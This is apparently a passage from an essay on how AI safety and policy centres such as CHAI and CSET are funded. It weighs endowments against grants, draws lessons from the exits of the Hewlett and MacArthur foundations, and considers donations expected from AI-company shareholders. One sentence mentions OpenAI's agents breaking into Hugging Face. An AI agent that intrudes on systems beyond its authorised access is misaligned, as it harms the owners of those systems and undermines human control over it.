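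An endowment would have avoided the search. The capital required is the yearly spending divided by the payout rate. Universities commonly pay out around 4.5 percent a year, which gives these amounts:

| Yearly income | Based on | Endowment at 4.5 percent |
|---|---|---|
| $2.4 million | CHAI's 2021 renewal | $53 million |
| $11 million | CSET's founding grant | $244 million |
| $15 million | CSET's average, 2019 to 2025 | $333 million |

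Open Philanthropy could not have endowed either center with what it gave. As an endowment, CHAI's founding grant would have produced $250,000 a year, enough for about four doctoral students. The whole $105 million for CSET would have produced $4.7 million a year, less than a third of what it received in an average year. If CSET had been endowed at the start, it would have had a smaller staff for decades but would never have had to lay everyone off.

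There is a good case for that trade. A center with a permanent income can publish work that its donor dislikes without worrying about the next grant. It can change directors without reassuring a funder at the same time, and the director can spend more time on research. It can also outlast its donors' interest, as Harvard's arms-control center, endowed by Ford, did after the Cold War.

An endowment protects a center only while its host university is willing to keep it open. An endowment for the Future of Humanity Institute would not have stopped Oxford from closing it, and the university would have kept the money. An endowment also removes the donor's best opportunity to correct a mistake. If CSET had been endowed and then drifted into work that its founders thought harmful, Open Philanthropy's money would have continued to fund it.

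Rising salaries are another problem, because AI researchers' pay has risen much faster than prices. A 4.5 percent payout keeps up with inflation only if investments earn at least 4.5 percent more than inflation. If the payout grows by 2.5 percent a year, in line with inflation, while the center's costs grow by 5 percent, then after 20 years the endowment will cover about 62 percent of the work it covered at first.

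Timing probably matters most to donors who expect transformative AI within a few decades. They have little reason to fund a think tank's salaries in 2070, but they should care a great deal about whether it can speak freely over the next 15 years, which an annual grant does not guarantee.

A fund that the center spends down over a set period would suit that donor better. If it earned 4.5 percent above inflation, about $118 million would provide $11 million a year for 15 years, at less than half the cost of a permanent endowment. Open Philanthropy gave CSET close to that amount, in four grants over a much shorter period. A permanent endowment makes somewhat more sense for CHAI, because it would cost less than one for CSET and the benefits of training professors and students build over decades. But a donor would have to endow CHAI without knowing who will run it after Russell.

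### Hewlett's planned exit

The Hewlett Foundation told its cybersecurity grantees to expect its funding to end. Its Cyber Initiative ran from 2014 to the end of 2023 and cost $163.6 million, most of it in 344 grants. The largest were one-time grants of $15 million each to MIT, Stanford and Berkeley to train people who understood both technology and policy.

An early assessment, the Hewlett Foundation's *Evaluation of network building* (2018), found the results of the big university grants less clear than those of some much smaller ones, partly because the big grants needed more time. It compared them with a $380,000 grant to Harvard's Berkman center that had quickly produced an influential report, *Don't Panic*.

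Informing Change's *Hewlett Cyber Initiative Summative Evaluation* (2023) concluded that the academic programs were well placed to continue. Enrollment had risen at the universities Hewlett supported, and other universities had started their own programs. The evaluators found it "unclear" whether the think tanks, including CSET, had the funding to last. This difference is unsurprising because students pay tuition and universities already employ professors, while a think tank has to raise money for nearly every salary.

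Informing Change finished its evaluation before Hewlett left, so its view of what would survive was a prediction. It also relied largely on interviews with Hewlett's staff, grantees, consultants and fellow funders, few of whom had a reason to be harsh. In *Marking the end of the Cyber Initiative*, Hewlett calls its work "indispensable" to the field but admits that it can't easily prove this. Interest in cybersecurity was growing anyway, and Hewlett thinks it created some of that interest and also benefited from it.

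The Hewlett Foundation kept funding CSET after its planned exit, but at a level that pays for two or three people. It had given CSET's work on AI and cybersecurity $5 million over five years, including a $3 million renewal announced by CSET. In December 2023, two weeks before the initiative closed, Hewlett gave CSET another $300,000 over two years, which reduced the yearly rate by 85 percent, from $1 million to $150,000. It gave a further $275,000 for one year in October 2024.

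Some of the people Informing Change interviewed thought that Hewlett's large early grants had discouraged other funders, who assumed the field had enough money. They suggested that Hewlett should have brought in partners from the start. CSET's $55 million launch and $42 million increase may have discouraged other foundations in the same way. The Center for Global Development avoided this problem by slowing its founding donor's payments as other money arrived.

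### MacArthur leaves nuclear policy

The MacArthur Foundation had supported work on nuclear weapons since the 1980s and, by its own estimate, was providing around 45 percent of philanthropic money for independent groups in the field. In 2021 it announced that it would end this funding. In *Hard Choices and Inspiring Creativity*, three of its staff, Chang, Kalionzes and Schlater, explain that they could not see a way to reach the program's ambitious goals in the time available.

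MacArthur Foundation's *Nuclear Challenges* describes a 2020 evaluation by the consulting firm ORS Impact, which found that the foundation's grantees had done a significant amount to reduce nuclear risk. They had developed credible policies, helped keep governments talking to each other and contributed to small reductions in the production and storage of nuclear material. But the evaluators did not think this would add up to the large change MacArthur wanted. A center that does good work can therefore still lose its funding if the funder's goal is one that no center could reach.

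The MacArthur Foundation tried to leave the nuclear field carefully. It spent roughly $30 million over three years on a final round of grants, according to its *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis*. Part of this was flexible support for the organizations that the rest of the field relied on. The final evaluation, which MacArthur published, found that many of these organizations had made progress on their finances, but also that the foundation had left at a "sensitive moment", when the risks were rising.

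Toma (2022) estimated in *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy* that the field would be short by about $5 million a year after 2023, even with new funders. That is a small sum for large foundations, but none was obliged to provide it. Toma also argued that large multi-year grants allow new approaches that small, restricted ones don't, so several small donors may not replace one large donor even if they give as much in total. In Inside Philanthropy's *MacArthur’s Big Bets Are Winding Down*, grantees said that MacArthur's departure from nuclear work was harder to absorb than its other exits because few other funders cared about the subject.

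Until recently, AI safety resembled nuclear policy in that one funder provided much of the money. The comparison is less worrying in 2026 because many more donors have become interested in AI. It still applies to a center such as CSET, since donors who are interested in AI may not fund that particular center.

### Leverhulme's ten years

The Leverhulme Trust made a longer commitment at the start, giving Cambridge £10 million over ten years for the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which opened in 2016 and studies the opportunities and dangers of AI. Berkeley was a partner, which is presumably why Russell was receiving $150,000 a year from the trust when CHAI opened.

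Leverhulme's ten-year term is twice as long as either of CHAI's main grants, and long enough for a researcher to finish a doctorate and then hold a job at the same center. It delays the need for new funding but doesn't remove it. The term was due to end around 2026, so it is too early to say what will survive. CHAI's money from Leverhulme was due to stop at about the same time as its 2021 renewal.

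### Money from AI companies' shareholders

The next large source of money may be people who own shares in AI companies. In September 2026 Alexander Berger told Smith that they might add "$40-ish billion" a year to American philanthropy, four or five times what the Gates Foundation spends. He was using a model by Nan Ransohoff, of the payments company Stripe, who estimated that the planned stock market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370 billion in new charitable assets and assumed that donors would spend 10 percent of them a year. At 5 percent, roughly the legal minimum for American private foundations, the figure would be $18.5 billion.

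Much of this would go to global health, animal welfare and other causes. Even so, 1 percent of $37 billion a year would pay for almost 25 centers with CSET's average funding.

Anthropic listed its shares on November 19, 2026. It raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). ABC News' *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026) reports that the listing valued the company at $1.5 trillion, which made its co-founders' charitable pledge worth $112 billion. Anthropic also plans to put 5 percent of its shares, about $75 billion at that valuation, into a public benefit fund.

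None of this helps a center that needs to pay salaries this winter. Many of Anthropic's 5,300 employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until the spring of 2027, more than a year after CHAI's last published grant expired. Pledges also tend to shrink or arrive late. Benjamin Soskis, who wrote the history of the Center for Global Development, told ABC News that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe".

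The amounts could also change quickly. If Anthropic's valuation fell back to its February level of $380 billion, the shares behind the $112 billion would be worth about $28 billion. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, argues that independent scrutiny of advanced AI is coming to depend on the market value of the companies under scrutiny. The example is Redwood Research, which OpenAI asked to help investigate after OpenAI's agents broke into the developer platform Hugging Face in July. Redwood depends on Coefficient for funding, and Coefficient expects new donors from Anthropic.

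Stan's concern is justified, particularly because a serious accident might cause AI companies' share prices to collapse, which would shrink the money for investigating accidents just when investigators needed it. Long grants would reduce the harm, but few donors would promise new ones during a crash.

Philanthropy has often relied on wealth from a single industry. When the Ford Foundation opened its center for the behavioral sciences in 1954, most of its assets were in Ford Motor shares, which it began to sell two years later. Unlike Harvard's arms-control scholars, whose work had nothing to do with cars, CSET and CHAI would be funded with money from the product they study, AI. Some of the policies they might recommend, such as a licensing system or a limit on training larger models, could make their donors poorer.

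New donors might not bring new views either. People who work at Anthropic have mostly accepted that a careful company should build advanced AI, and they may prefer to fund researchers who agree. They will also struggle to spend so much. Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, the introduction to a debate between Berger and the political theorist Rob Reich, asks whether there are enough talented people to fund. The field is much larger than it was in 2016, but dozens of donors looking for the next Russell or Matheny would probably compete for the same few people and then settle for weaker ones.

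A donor can reduce the financial risk by selling shares early and giving a center cash. Endowments that permanently paid CHAI $2.4 million a year and CSET $11 million a year would together cost about $298 million, roughly a quarter of 1 percent of the Anthropic founders' pledge. Once the centers were endowed, a fall in Anthropic's share price would not greatly affect either one if the universities diversified the investments, although the donors would still have chosen which centers to make permanent.
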